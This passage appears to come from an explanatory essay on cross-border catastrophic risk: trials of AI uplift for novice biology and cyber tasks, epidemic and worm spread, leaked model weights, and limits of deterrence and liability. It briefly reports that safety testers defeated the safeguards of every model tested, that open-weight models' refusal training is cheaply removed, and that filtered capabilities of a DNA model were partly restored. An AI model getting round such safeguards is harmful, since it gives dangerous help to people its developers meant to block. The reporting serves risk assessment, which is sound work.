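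Ten years later an American entrepreneur, Luke Iseman, launched balloons from Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in an attempt to reflect sunlight. He then founded a start-up, Make Sunsets, to sell "cooling credits" for further launches. Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the company continued in the United States. A few balloons have no measurable effect on the climate. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree.

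Some people are already willing to attempt climate intervention alone, but they cannot yet afford to do it on a scale that matters. Weitzman estimates that serious cooling would cost $8 billion a year, far more than a start-up could spend. By contrast, very few people want to use biological weapons, and the main question is how many of those few could acquire the skill.

### What AI adds in the laboratory

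Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might supply some of that skill. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much a model improves what people can do, usually compared with having only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' filters against dangerous biology questions were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, without a teacher or written protocols, on five tasks that resemble the stages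 of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made is not known to cause disease.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI makes novices worse and only weak evidence that it doesn't help, because the statistical margin runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times it. The researchers had designed the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

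Other results suggest a modest benefit. With AI, 69 per cent of participants succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they stopped. In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. The same model gave an estimate of 1.3 for the core tasks together, so small gains at each stage did not multiply into a large gain at the end.

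The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to do a delicate procedure. Participants with AI considered it less useful after eight weeks than after two, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials covertly, and never had to join the stages into one continuous project. It was harder in that they had only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined group could spend years. Even under these limits, about one novice in 17 completed the core tasks, with or without AI. That is a small share, but more than one would expect if only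 a long apprenticeship could teach such skills.

An uplift of 1.4 would not change the overall risk much by itself. If AI made 1.4 times as many people capable of an attack, and they were just as willing to attack as before, the expected number of attacks would rise by 40 per cent. That is small compared with the range of assumptions about willingness that Sotos considers, which differ by a factor of a hundred. It matters more whether later models provide a much larger uplift.

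### What AI adds on the computer

Novices gain far more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of questions and computer exercises relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices did not get the best possible results from the models, which often did better alone. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

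The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar gap in planning. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without expertise who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if one person in ten could write a feasible protocol without AI, about one in three could do it with AI. The institute checked a selection of AI-generated protocols in a laboratory.

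UK AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used the models and how well they grew cells. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because keen participants in the UK AISI studies may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully. UK AISI also gives no comparison with novices who lacked a model, so its finding shows that a novice with AI can succeed, as the Boston trial also showed, but not how much of the success was due to the AI.

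Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review this research and conclude that AI helps mainly with digital tasks. They think how much it helps also depends on the user. A lone novice gains information but still has to do the physical work, while an organised group can divide the work among people with different skills and put the same information to practical use. Someone with university training in biology may gain more than a novice because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

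Tests by AI companies give some support to the last point. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model in which 33 biologists with doctorates planned hypothetical biological catastrophes. Those with the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic was assessing its own model, but it had little reason to exaggerate the danger of a product it was trying to sell.

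Reflection, a smaller company, reached a more reassuring conclusion from weaker evidence. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, but did no laboratory work. They used either Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect, and comparing two models cannot show how much either adds to an internet search.

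Machines may take over some of the physical work too. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks such as designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots. Agents are models that can use software tools and carry out many steps by themselves. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts, and a fairly small OpenAI model wrote a program that directed a robot to assemble DNA successfully. Chan and colleagues mention another system that grows cells with a two-armed robot about as well as people do by hand. Such equipment could make up for a novice's lack of manual skill. For now, somebody still has to buy it, install it and supply it with materials, so it is more useful to a well-funded group than to an amateur.

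### Software

Cyberattacks don't require laboratory work, so an AI model that can find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it can do most of the work of an attack. Malicious code can also copy itself, which lets a few people cause damage in many countries.

UK AISI grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later they completed half, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete a task that usually requires an expert with more than ten years of experience. Models also became able to complete longer tasks, from those that would take a human expert under ten minutes in early 2023 to those that would take over an hour by mid-2025. UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling at least every eight months.

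The same models did much worse at whole attacks. On a simulated network where an intruder had to complete a chain of steps, they increasingly managed the easiest of the first three steps but seldom the next two. These tests covered models released up to October 2025. Newer models are more capable, so the results show the trend better than they show what an attacker could do now.

Companies try to stop criminals from using their models in this way, mainly by training the models to refuse and by monitoring what people ask. UK AISI found ways around these safeguards in every system it tested. Getting around them now takes more effort, at least in biology. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the safeguards of one model and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

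Better safeguards do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models. People can download these models, run them on their own machines, and cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse requests. In a later comparison, UK AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So when a closed model gains a dangerous cyber skill, small actors can expect to have an unrestricted model with a similar skill about half a year later.

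Specialised biological models present the same difficulty. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect people to make it less useful for designing them. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers trained the model further on 110 such viruses and recovered some of the missing ability, although it remained modest.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics cite Aum's failure to make a biological weapon that killed many people. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that if a group with so much money, dedication and staff could not do it, the task must be much harder than alarmed commentators suppose. Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. The head of Aum's biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology,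 but he lacked practical experience with bacteria. At the launch of his team's study, Danzig said that a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Secret groups are also bad places to do science. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared the police could trace its purchases. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Asahara changed priorities on a whim, and his followers moved on to mass production without evidence that what they were making would work. After repeated failures, he decided that the American government had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

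By Bleek's count, Aum's programme and the anthrax letters are the only known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or any aerosolised biological weapon. Most terrorists have political aims, and a pandemic would kill their own supporters along with their enemies.

States have done far more with these weapons than private groups have. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people over several decades. When anthrax leaked from one of its plants at Sverdlovsk in 1979, at least 66 people died, more than in Aum's two main sarin attacks and the anthrax letters combined. A sceptic can conclude that if states needed such large organisations, a handful of amateurs are unlikely to match them, and that governments worried about biological weapons should perhaps worry first about other governments.

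The comparison with states is limited because the Soviet programme was designed to arm missiles and bombers for a world war, and so had to produce tonnes of agents that would survive storage and delivery. Someone trying to start an epidemic with a contagious virus would not need large quantities, because the first people infected would spread it. They would still need a suitable virus, however, and obtaining one takes skill.

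### Why the past may be a poor guide

The main reply to the sceptics is that the skill required is falling, so past failures are becoming a weaker guide to future attempts. Bleek found Aum's record both reassuring and worrying. The cult failed partly because biology is hard, but at least as much because it made mistakes that a later group may avoid. He also stresses that failure did not discourage Aum, which went from killing individuals to attempting mass murder, and from failed biological weapons to sarin that worked.

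There are too few past failures to prove much. Rosenau counts only one group, Aum, that tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents, and one failure would not be surprising even if such attempts usually succeeded. The sceptical argument has to rest on why Aum failed and whether those reasons still apply.

Some of these obstacles may apply less now. According to Bleek, Aum tested its botulinum liquid on mice, which showed no signs of poisoning, and sprayed it anyway. A language model could have helped the cult's scientists find out what was wrong, though it could not have made their leader listen to bad news. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that people exaggerate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and that current models can accurately guide a user through remaking poliovirus. The Boston trial partly supports this view. Its organisers had expected novices to find cell growth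 difficult, because it depends on sterile technique and a practised eye, yet more than half succeeded without AI. But accurate instructions are of limited use to people who can't carry them out, and most participants failed at the later stages.

Whether falling skill requirements matter much depends on why there have been so few attacks. Bostrom's estimate of the apocalyptic residual implies that thousands of people would destroy civilisation if they could, yet the record contains only one serious programme with anything like that aim. Thousands of people may want to attack but lack the ability, in which case each advance that spreads the ability is dangerous. Or Bostrom's estimate may be far too high, in which case the same advances would add very little risk. The historical record fits both explanations, and relying on it is dangerous because nobody would find out which was correct until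 many people had the capability.

Much of the harm people fear most is still a projection. Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which researchers have used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it works. Researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses were viable. To cause a pandemic, a virus would also need to spread well between people, make them seriously ill and escape their immunity, and a novel DNA sequence doesn't guarantee any of these.

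AI may help states and skilled insiders before it helps amateurs. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less in relative terms, because they already have experts, but think that even a small improvement could matter more for a state with trained staff and advanced laboratories. An organised group like Aum, with money, premises and a few half-trained scientists, falls between a state and a lone novice, and the published laboratory trials have not tested people with partial training. The best of these trials used novices and models from 2025. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and similar trials with partly trained participants would do more to settle the argument than another test of novices.

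## Why does the harm cross borders so quickly?

The sarin that Aum Shinrikyo released on the Tokyo subway killed nobody outside the city. A contagious virus released in the same trains could have reached other continents, because each infected person can infect several more. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, multiply in the same way. Whoever releases a virus or worm has to supply only the first copy. The copies then travel on trade, tourism and data networks, which are expensive to close because so much else depends on them. People have to copy information such as a virus's genetic sequence themselves, but doing so costs almost nothing and they can send it anywhere.

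### How fast an epidemic grows

Epidemiologists describe the growth of an outbreak with two numbers. The basic reproduction number (R0) is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak can keep growing only if R0 is above 1. The doubling time is how long the number of infections takes to double. It depends on R0 and on the generation time, the average interval between one infection and the infections it causes.

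Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions*, estimated that when the virus behind COVID-19 began to spread in China, each infected person passed it to about 2.57 others on average (its R0). Assuming an average of 7.5 days between catching the virus and passing it on, they found that infections doubled every 4.2 days, which is about a 140-fold increase in a month. Doubling would take about 5.5 days if everyone passed the virus on exactly 7.5 days after catching it. It is faster because some people infect others sooner, and those early infections have more time to multiply.

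### Effective distance

In the Middle Ages a disease such as the Black Death spread across Europe roughly as a wave, reaching nearby towns before distant ones. Air travel has broken this pattern, since a virus can reach a city on another continent before it reaches a village an hour's drive away. Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, showed that the wave reappears if one measures distance by passenger traffic. They define the effective distance from one airport to another that it has flights to as

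d = 1 − ln P,

where P is the share of passengers leaving the first airport who fly to the second, and ln is the natural logarithm. If half of them go there, the distance is 1.7. If one in a thousand does, it is 7.9. For a journey with several legs, the distances of the legs are added together. The logarithm makes this work, because the chance of completing several legs is the product of the separate chances, and logarithms turn products into sums. The effective distance between any two places is the length of the shortest route between them.

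The shortest route is often indirect. Suppose that one in a thousand passengers leaving A flies directly to B, while half fly to a hub, and a tenth of the passengers leaving the hub fly to B. The effective distance is 7.9 by the direct route and 5.0 through the hub, so an infection will probably arrive through the hub. Effective distance also depends on direction. Most passengers from a small airport may fly to the nearest hub, but only a tiny share of the hub's passengers fly back to that airport, so a disease spreads more easily from the small town to the hub than in the other direction.

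Brockmann and Helbing tested the idea on a simulated epidemic that began in Hong Kong and spread through 4,069 airports. Distance in kilometres accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in arrival times, and effective distance for 97 per cent. This is a fairly easy test compared with real epidemics, because the simulation moves infected people using the same flight data used to calculate effective distance. In the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, which began in Mexico, distance in kilometres accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in when 140 countries confirmed their first case. Effective distance was clearly related to arrival times in that pandemic and in the 2003 SARS epidemic, although the data were much noisier than in the simulation, partly because countries do not always notice their first case promptly.

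The arrival time is roughly the effective distance divided by a speed. The distance depends only on the flights and the speed mainly on the disease, so scientists can estimate the relative order of arrivals before they know how infectious a new disease is. *Epidemic Arrival Times; Theory, Discussion, and Limitations* (2020) gives the example of predicting that an epidemic from Vancouver will take twice as long to reach Istanbul as to reach Rio de Janeiro. So a country with busy air links to a dangerous laboratory's city cannot rely on geographic distance for protection.

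### SARS in 2003 and Omicron in 2021

SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002. On 21 February 2003, Liu Jianlun, a doctor from Guangdong province, checked into the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong while ill. He stayed one night and infected at least 16 other guests on his floor, according to *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*. One of them flew home to Canada on 23 February, according to RFE/RL. Three tourists took the virus home to Singapore two days later, and a businessman who had shared a lift with Liu carried it to Hanoi, The Independent reports. Within 11 weeks of the first case in Hong Kong, SARS had reached another 27 countries or special regions (Cherry, 2004, *The chronology of the 2002–2003 SARS mini pandemic*). About 4,000 cases outside mainland China and Taiwan can be traced to Liu's stay.

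COVID-19 spread further and faster. By 3 March 2020, less than six weeks after China closed off Wuhan, 72 other countries had confirmed cases. The Omicron variant was faster still:

- 8 November 2021: the date of the earliest known sample, from South Africa, according to *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations*.
- 5 to 18 November: the probable period of Omicron's first arrival in England, as Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, inferred from virus genomes.
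- 24 November: South Africa reported the variant to the World Health Organization.
- 26 November: Britain restricted travel from southern Africa.
- 29 November: ten countries outside Africa, among them Australia, Canada and Germany, had found it.
- 25 December: 108 countries had reported it, by the count in *A Systematic Review on the Emergence of Omicron Variant*.

South Africa reported Omicron quickly, within about two weeks of the first samples, but the variant was probably already in England. Tsui and colleagues grouped the English cases into lineages, each descended from one arrival. Six of the eight largest lineages were in the country by 22 November. Only about 6 per cent of the arrivals came before mid-December, but they led to about 80 per cent of the infections reported by the end of January, because the earliest infections had the most time to double.

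Tsui and colleagues identified at least 6,455 separate introductions of the virus to England, and about 70 per cent led to no further spread that they could detect. The true share may be lower, since they had genomes from only about 1 per cent of confirmed cases and would have missed some small outbreaks. Even an infectious disease often dies out after one introduction, because many infected people infect nobody. This gives some protection against a single laboratory accident but little against repeated introductions. If each introduction has a 70 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all ten out of ten do is about 3 per cent.

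SARS reached many countries, but health authorities stopped it within months by finding and isolating patients. This worked because people with SARS were usually most infectious when they were visibly ill. COVID-19 was much harder to stop because people could pass it on before they had symptoms.

### What travel restrictions can do

Governments often respond to a foreign outbreak by restricting travel, and a short calculation shows why this usually gains them days or weeks. Suppose a government cuts travel from the infected region to a fraction f of its normal level. The number of infected arrivals falls to the same fraction, but it returns to its old level once infections in that region have multiplied by 1/f. The delay is therefore

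doubling time × log₂(1/f).

If cases in an outbreak double every 4.2 days, halving travel delays its spread to other countries by 4.2 days, cutting travel by 90 per cent delays it by 14 days, and cutting travel by 99 per cent delays it by 28 days.

Most detailed models give delays of about this length. *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* cites an estimate that a 90 per cent cut in air travel would delay pandemic influenza's arrival in Britain by one to two weeks, and a 99.9 per cent cut by up to two months. *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* modelled the 2009 pandemic and found delays of less than 20 days for every country, even if the restrictions had begun six weeks before the international alert. According to *Controlling Pandemic Flu*, flights would have to fall by at least 95 per cent to significantly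 reduce total cases worldwide.

Near-total travel restrictions sometimes delay the export of cases much longer than the formula predicts. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* reviews a simulation in which an 80 per cent cut in travel delayed it by about 5 days, a 90 per cent cut by 12 days and a 99 per cent cut by 132 days. The last delay is presumably so long because the epidemic can pass its peak before an infected traveller gets through, whereas the formula assumes that infections abroad keep doubling.

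China closed Wuhan, the source of the outbreak, on 23 January 2020. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that this delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because there were already about 7,500 infections outside the city. They estimated a larger effect abroad, where the closure at first cut the number of cases arriving from China by 77 per cent. Within a few weeks, imported cases were rising again as travellers brought the virus from Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. In their model, if other countries cut travel with China by 90 per cent and China did nothing else, they would still detect 35 imported cases a day by 1 March, compared with five if China also reduced transmission by a quarter.

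Observational evidence is harder to interpret than the models. The same review of influenza measures describes a season when international flights fell by 27 per cent and deaths peaked two weeks later than usual, but influenza seasons vary by that much anyway. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reports that Chinese cities which banned travel before their first case had fewer cases than cities which waited. However, cities with few links to Wuhan would have had more time to act and fewer infected visitors. Genetic evidence in *New Phylogenetic Models Incorporating Interval-Specific Dispersal Dynamics Improve Inference of Disease Spread* indicates that the virus's global spread slowed around 2 February 2020, by which time 34 countries had banned flights to or from China. The slowdown was temporary, and China's own lockdowns may explain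 part of it.

Gangavarapu, Abdo and colleagues (2025) give the most sceptical assessment in *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions*. Iraq banned travel from India on 27 April 2021 to keep out the Delta variant, but the genomes they analysed suggest that Delta had arrived in early February. Some later introductions came through neighbouring countries, so a ban on travel from India could not stop them. In countries with good genetic surveillance and many travellers from where the variant was first detected, Omicron typically arrived ten days before the restrictions, and Delta more than a month before.

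Gangavarapu and colleagues conclude that such restrictions are ineffective. Their evidence is strong against bans on travel from one country after somebody detects a new variant there, but it doesn't show how many more infections would have arrived without the bans. They also estimate that Australia, which had almost closed its borders, delayed Delta by 49 days. They present this as a failure because Delta still got in, but seven weeks is long enough to vaccinate many people if a vaccine exists. An island that closes its borders early can gain useful time, but most countries have land borders and learn of the danger too late.

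### Computer worms

On 25 January 2003 somebody released the Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured its growth by monitoring blocks of internet addresses. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 in all. Going from one infection to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which would take 68 days at the early pace of COVID-19 and a little over two minutes at Slammer's initial pace. Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic was clogging the networks.

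Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. An infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Infections by Code Red, a 2001 worm that had to wait for an answer from each address, doubled every 37 minutes. Because Slammer picked addresses at random, a computer in Seoul was as likely a target as one in the next room. About 43 per cent of the infected machines were in the United States, 12 per cent in South Korea and 6 per cent in China.

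Slammer's traffic alone disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre near Seattle, although it carried no instructions to destroy or steal anything. Many network operators blocked it within an hour, which is fast for people but was far too late to limit the number of infections. Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw six months earlier, but the owners of the infected machines had not installed it.

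*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes the worm's author, then unidentified, as a decent but unremarkable programmer. According to the paper, much of the code came from an attack that somebody else had published, and the author made three mistakes in the rest. So the worm required no rare skill, and one person could have written it, just as a young man in the Philippines wrote the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000.

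Two worms in 2017 did far more damage. WannaCry, which began to spread on 12 May, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Estimates of the losses range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. A British security researcher limited the harm by registering a web address found in the code, which happened to switch the worm off.

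NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through the internal networks of companies with offices in Ukraine. Microsoft found infections in 65 countries. The worm looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently, and it cost the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

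The United States, Britain and other governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Each country denies the accusation. Both worms show how quickly this kind of harm spreads, but if the accusations are right, they are not evidence of what a small actor can do. NotPetya also damaged companies in Russia, which shows that an attacker may be unable to confine a worm to its target.

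### Information and model weights

Both worms used EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency reportedly developed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had patched the underlying flaw a month earlier, but nobody could take the tool back from the people who had downloaded it.

One laboratory and one journal are enough to give a result to the whole world, as Angle Journal points out. Publication is also irreversible, because every copy is as good as the original and its owner can make more. To undo a release, a government would have to find every copy, including those on disconnected disks and in countries that refuse to help, and it would never know whether it had succeeded. Even if it had, people would remember what they had read. An author who decides not to publish, by contrast, can still publish later.

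An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. They are stored in ordinary files that people can copy. A company can correct or switch off a dangerous model while the weights are only on its own servers, but once they are public, it can't do this to other people's copies. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. Developers abroad can also build products on a published model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that spreads false health advice through a medical chatbot built on an American open model.

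Even so, information does no damage until somebody uses it, which may require skill, materials or, for a large model, expensive computers. Defenders can also make the information less useful. EternalBlue no longer works on a patched computer, and a vaccine can reduce the danger from a published virus sequence. But these defenses have to reach almost everyone at risk, and both Slammer and WannaCry infected computers whose owners had had weeks or months to install a patch.

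### Cooling the atmosphere

Sulphate particles in the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up, would affect every country even though they do not multiply, because winds carry them around the world. Rain washes such particles out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, so they can stay there for a year or more. The cloud from Mount Pinatubo's eruption circled the Earth in about three weeks. The particles reflect sunlight wherever they go, and no country can keep them out of its airspace.

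If something does not replicate, its effect is limited by how much of it somebody supplies. Angle Journal cites an estimate that offsetting the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would mean raising sulphate emissions to between 15 and 30 times their natural rate for long periods, whereas volcanoes rarely do more than double that rate. The sponsor would also have to keep flying to replace particles that fall out of the air, which would give other governments time to notice and object. The sponsor could stop, but that can be dangerous, because if greenhouse gases have built up in the meantime, the warming that the particles were offsetting would return within a few years.

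### Harm that stays local

Most chemical and radiological weapons neither replicate nor travel on global winds. A poison weakens as it disperses, so an attacker needs more of it to harm a larger area. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and shared its glowing caesium with relatives and neighbours. Four people died and the authorities screened more than 100,000, but the contamination remained almost entirely within the region.

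The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is the main exception. Fallout from the reactor crossed much of Europe, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some Welsh farms until 2012. It came from the burning core of a large power station, which held far more radioactive material than a small group could plausibly obtain. A group could still try to sabotage a reactor, but it would have to get past the guards and safety systems at a single site, and the host country would have strong reasons to stop it.

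## Why do deterrence, liability and national law leave gaps?

Societies normally discourage dangerous behaviour by punishing it, letting victims sue, or setting safety rules in advance. These methods all work best when the harm is limited and the culprit and victims live under the same government. A government that guards its nuclear reactors mainly protects its own people, but if it supervises its virologists or programmers badly, most of the victims may live abroad.

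### Deterrence

In the standard economic account of crime, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, people hold back when the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity, so a government can raise it by catching more offenders or by punishing them more harshly. But severity depends on what the offender cares about. A prison sentence would not deter someone who intends to die in the attack, as all 19 hijackers did on 11 September 2001. Nor would it deter the people Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves.

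The threat of arrest can hasten an attack. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders expected a police raid when the group released sarin in the Tokyo subway, apparently to disrupt the raid. Japan executed the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, and 12 of his followers in 2018, 23 years after the attack.

Deterrence works better on people who act for gain, but only if they expect to be identified and caught. Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters spent years pursuing the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the US government later settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million. Identifying a suspect abroad may not lead to an arrest. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the WannaCry worm in 2018 and six Russian military officers over NotPetya in 2020. North Korea replied that the programmer did not exist, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

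People who believe they are helping may be willing to accept punishment. Daniel Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison for leaking the Pentagon Papers. Careless people respond to penalties only if they think an accident is likely enough to worry about. Harsh penalties also give them a reason to hide accidents when other countries most need a warning. For more than a decade, the Soviet government blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on contaminated meat.

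Governments can also threaten other governments that tolerate terrorists. The United States overthrew Afghanistan's Taliban government in 2001 because it had sheltered al-Qaeda, and others have reason to fear the same. Such a threat works only on a government that knows about the terrorists and can stop them. The Japanese police had not noticed Aum's attempts to spread botulinum toxin in 1990, so a threat against Japan would have made no difference.

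### The judgment-proof problem

Liability is supposed to make people careful by charging them for the harm they cause. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed its main weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person or firm is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court orders, even with insurance.

In the standard model of the problem, a firm spends x on precautions, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, is as low as possible. A firm that would have to pay for all the harm has the same goal. But a firm whose assets, y, are worth less than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and spends too little on precautions.

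For example, suppose that a company's work has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected cost to the world is $1 billion a year. If the company has only $10 million, it can expect to pay at most $1,000 a year in damages, one millionth of that cost. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to the world but only $500 to the company. Harm on this scale is plausible. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

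Courts often make a firm pay only if it was negligent, meaning it took less care than the law requires. This gives firms an extra reason to take the required care, because those that do owe nothing. But if the required precautions cost $1 million a year, the company in the example would still save money by skipping them and risking damages it could never pay.

Large companies have more to lose, but they can run out of money too. A company worth $1 trillion would face only a tenth of the expected cost in the example. Tokyo Electric Power, one of the world's largest utilities, had unlimited liability under Japanese law for the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, but carried only 120 billion yen of cover. By 2016 the government estimated that compensation, clean-up and dismantling the reactors would cost 21.5 trillion yen, about 180 times its cover. The state had already taken control of the company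 to keep it solvent.

Liability also fails when nobody sues. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell points out that the chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens the incentive to take care, just as a lack of assets does. If the company in the example had only a one in ten chance of being sued after a disaster, its expected bill would fall from $1,000 to $100. Global harm is often hard to trace. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or an animal, so a victim could not prove in court that a particular laboratory was responsible.

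Claims are even harder to bring across borders. Tran explains that the claimant must first establish which country's courts can hear the case and which country's law applies, often that of the place where the damage occurred. Standards of compensation also differ, and some countries have weak courts. These questions can arise even in a small claim, such as the one the mayor of an Australian town considered bringing against OpenAI, an American company, because its ChatGPT chatbot had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not go through with it. Victims of a pandemic would have to bring millions of claims under nearly 200 legal systems.

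Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a partial remedy for AI. When a system causes a small accident that could easily have been far worse, courts would charge the developer punitive damages based on the disaster it had risked. Developers would then pay for the risk while they still existed and had money. Suppose the company in the example has a 1 in 100 chance each year of such a near miss. A court would have to award $100 billion each time to charge it the full $1 billion a year on average. The proposal could influence the richest AI developers, but a company with $10 million would go bankrupt after the first award, so it could expect to pay at most $100,000 a year. Some disasters also happen without a smaller accident first.

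### Insurance and regulation

One response to the judgment-proof problem is to make people buy liability insurance before they do anything dangerous. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), Shavell finds that this tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are. For example, a laboratory that tested its staff every week could pay a lower premium. If insurers can't observe this, compulsory insurance tends to make people less careful, because they pay the same premium however careful they are and the insurer pays for any accident.

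Compulsory insurance can also shut out people who have useful work to do but little money, which Shavell counts as a possible drawback. This matters less when the activity puts the whole world at risk, since a start-up that can't afford to insure against a pandemic arguably should not be allowed to do work that could cause one. Still, insurance would favour rich organisations over poor ones, and rich organisations are not always safer.

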